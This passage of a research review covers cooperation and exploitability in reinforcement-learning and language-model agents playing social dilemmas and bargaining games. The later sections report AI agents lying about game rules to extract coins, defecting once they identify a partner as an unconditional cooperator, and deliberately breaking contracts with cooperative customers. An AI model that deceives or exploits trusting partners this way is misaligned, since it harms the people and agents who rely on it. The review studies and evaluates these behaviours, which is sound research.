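The cooperation-trained partner doesn't seem to have reciprocated. Because each act of cooperation costs the player 1/4 and gives the partner 3/4, the two players' scores reveal how often each of them cooperated. The cooperation-trained agent cooperated in about 60% of rounds with every partner, including the one that almost always defected. (This check is original to this report.)

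ARCTIC's score of 57.84 therefore measures how it plays with a generous partner, not with one that retaliates against defection. ARCTIC cooperated in about 49% of rounds and its partner in 60%, so ARCTIC received cooperation slightly more often than it offered it.

Roman and colleagues included tit-for-tat in simpler simulations without neural networks, and averaged the results over 200 runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ARCTIC quickly began to cooperate with tit-for-tat at the threshold rate. In the Stag Hunt, ARCTIC learned to cooperate fully with every partner except the adversary by the end of the 100 rounds, if the threshold and the expected level of cooperation were high enough. Those partners included copies of itself, so the trained networks' Stag Hunt results may partly reflect how they were trained.

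The hostile partner was also easy to resist. An agent that stops cooperating after a few losses will pass a test against a constant defector, but it may still lose to a partner that earns its trust before betraying it. Li and Huang's poker tests included an opponent of that kind, and a test for social dilemmas should include one too.

The scores come from only three training runs and have no published error ranges, so small differences between them mean little. Large differences, such as 27 against 73, are more convincing. ARCTIC also requires designers to know the security value and which move counts as cooperation. These games were simple enough for them to know both, but Roman and colleagues name both requirements as obstacles to using ARCTIC in larger environments.

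### Learners that stop cooperating with copies of themselves

Copies can fail to cooperate even when they start with no particular caution. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one neural network, which estimated the long-run value of cooperating and defecting. Engineers often share a network this way to speed up training.

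Weng and Lee varied exploration, meaning how randomly the agents chose their moves during training, and the harshness of the payoffs. In this report's terms, they raised g and ℓ from 0.1 to 0.4, keeping the two equal.

Cooperation fell as the agents explored more or the payoffs became more severe. The more the agents explored, the milder the payoffs had to be for cooperation to stay above 55%. The pattern was consistent across 30 training runs per setting, with cooperation measured after training ended.

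The payoffs alone don't explain the collapse. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the break-even probability p* is at most about 0.4%, even for the harshest payoffs. But the formula for p* assumes two players, while each agent on the grid makes one move against all four neighbours and so can't single out a defector. Each agent also sees only the previous round.

Weng and Lee trace the failure to the shared network. As exploration increased, the network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were almost equal. Training remained stable, so a designer who checked only for stability would have missed the problem.

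They tried two remedies:

- Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. But the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee had to set the cutoff for collapse at 15% cooperation instead of 55%, so this is weak evidence that grouping helps.
- Telling the network both how much the agents were exploring and how far training had progressed kept cooperation steady as exploration increased. Providing only one of these helped in some settings and not in others.

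Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. It was low at every level of exploration on a small-world network, where a few long-range links connect distant agents. In the detailed results, agents on a random network cooperated about as much as those on the grid, although the abstract attributes low cooperation to random networks.

Weng and Lee didn't include a hostile partner, so their experiment covers only the cooperative half of the test. Their results and ARCTIC's together show that designers can't assume an agent will cooperate with its own copies.

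### Training a language model to cooperate without being exploited

Piche and colleagues ran the most complete recent test of both aims. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy language models. They also tried a method called Advantage Alignment on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

The method adds a term to the usual training signal. The term strengthens moves that also benefit the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner when it has done worse. This teaches the agent to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. The agent also trains against earlier versions of itself, so it doesn't learn to play only with its latest copy. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished agent can play without it.

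In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with copies, or 98% of the gain from cooperation. Without the extra term, they averaged 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Both averages come from a comparison using three training runs. Against a constant defector, the agent was exploited only in the first round. It lost one point, or 5% of the gain from cooperation over ten rounds, the same as tit-for-tat would lose.

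The other two games involve bargaining. In one, two agents divide hats, books and balls, which they may value differently. Each agent submits a proposal, and the game divides the items in proportion to what the two ask for. They earn the most together if each item goes to the agent who values it more. In the other game, Trust-and-Split, the agents divide coins. Neither knows how much the coins are worth to the other, but each can send a message before the split.

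The next table shows how the agents did. It measures both shares from what two greedy agents earn together, because there is no published security value for these games. (The shares are calculated here from average payoffs.)

| Agent | Items: safety lost to a greedy partner | Items: gain won with a copy | Coins: safety lost to a greedy partner | Coins: gain won with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
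| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always cooperative | 31% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Advantage Alignment | 1% | 60% | 6% | 63% |

Piche and colleagues report that the agents achieved about 86% of the maximum total payoff when dividing items. Two greedy agents already achieve about 65%, so training closed about 60% of the gap between greedy play and the maximum. The 60% figure shows more clearly how much cooperation the training added.

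The averages also include failed training runs. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned the greedy payoff in Trust-and-Split, the other six won about 84% of the gain. The failures are less damaging than the average suggests if a developer tests several trained agents and deploys only a good one.

The agents weren't entirely fair. When they divided items with a partner that always cooperated, they averaged 134 points and the partner averaged 103. They had learned to punish defection, but also to take advantage of partners that never defected.

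### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit an agent that had finished training. This is a harder test than pairing it with a partner that always defects, because the new agents can search for its weaknesses.

A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it. After about 50 training steps, the new agent was earning more than GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, a game where the value of the coins depends on who holds the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and asked for more coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. Training against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, produced an agent that could exploit it after about 150 steps, although that experiment had only one training run.

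The same training failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment. The new agents could not earn more by exploiting them and learned to cooperate instead.

Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee, since failing to find a weakness doesn't prove there isn't one. The method also didn't transfer easily to another model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct. With the same settings, all three training runs broke down and the model produced malformed text.

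Prompting the model could not replace training it. Telling it to play tit-for-tat worked reasonably well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the strategy only requires copying the partner's last move. Such prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games, where the model first has to judge whether a proposal counts as defection.

### Whether language models respond to payoffs and length

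Some language models cooperate more when the payoffs are milder or the game is longer, as the formula for p* predicts. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large defected more as the payoffs got harsher. Developers have since replaced these models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied the discount factor in a game where agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another and can gossip about how others behave. Most models, especially those designed for reasoning, cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. With five runs per setting, this is moderate evidence that reasoning models take the future into account.

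*CoopEval* (2026), however, cites studies from 2025 in which reasoning models cooperated less. Both results could be correct, because a model can cooperate less on average but still respond more strongly to the length of the game.

Models also respond to changes that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves p* unchanged, substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt. A designer should therefore test a model with the actual payoffs and language it will encounter.

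Interpreting a model's cooperation also requires knowing what it was told about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk to each other cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper described a game with a known maximum length, but the later version explains that the models were never told this length. The high cooperation rate therefore doesn't show that they ignored backward induction.

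### Why testing with a copy isn't enough

Small changes to a prompt can make a test with copies misleading. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Piche and colleagues. They instructed each model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in its opponent. They presented these instructions as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

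The next table shows how much cooperation between copies changed, in percentage points, compared with plain prose.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

For GPT-5.2, the bulleted list reduced cooperation from 98% to 23%. The average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round, which is 74% of the gain from cooperation. The four models differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

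Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 against copies of itself and against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Switching from prose to a table changed its cooperation rate by an average of 59 points against these four other partners, an effect that testing only against copies would have missed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was 43 points against the four partners and 14 between copies.

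Some of the variation could come from how the experiment handled errors. If a model twice gave an answer that the program couldn't read, the program counted it as a defection. Reporting unreadable answers separately would help keep formatting problems from being mistaken for hostility.

### Newer models and cooperative partners

Recent results suggest that language models may be better at protecting themselves than at treating cooperative partners well. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas without knowing which of five fixed strategies it faced. One of the strategies was to always cooperate. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from each sentence of its written reasoning. Once the model had identified its partner as an unconditional cooperator, it became much more likely to defect.

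That is only one example, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found similar behaviour in stronger models. In its games, a customer and a supplier agree on a contract and then decide whether to honour it. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than a cooperative reference agent, but did so by breaking their agreements with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games.

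A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified about 94% of customers' violations and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate. The models kept breaking agreements even as the probability of being able to meet the terms rose from 55% to 95%, so difficult contracts weren't the cause.

The models were much harder to exploit. Against a partner that defected immediately, they defected in return in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. In at most 22% of games, they kept honouring an agreement after the other side had broken it. These contracts aren't a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the percentages can't be compared directly with ARCTIC's. But testing these models only against a defector would not have shown how often they betray a partner that keeps its word.
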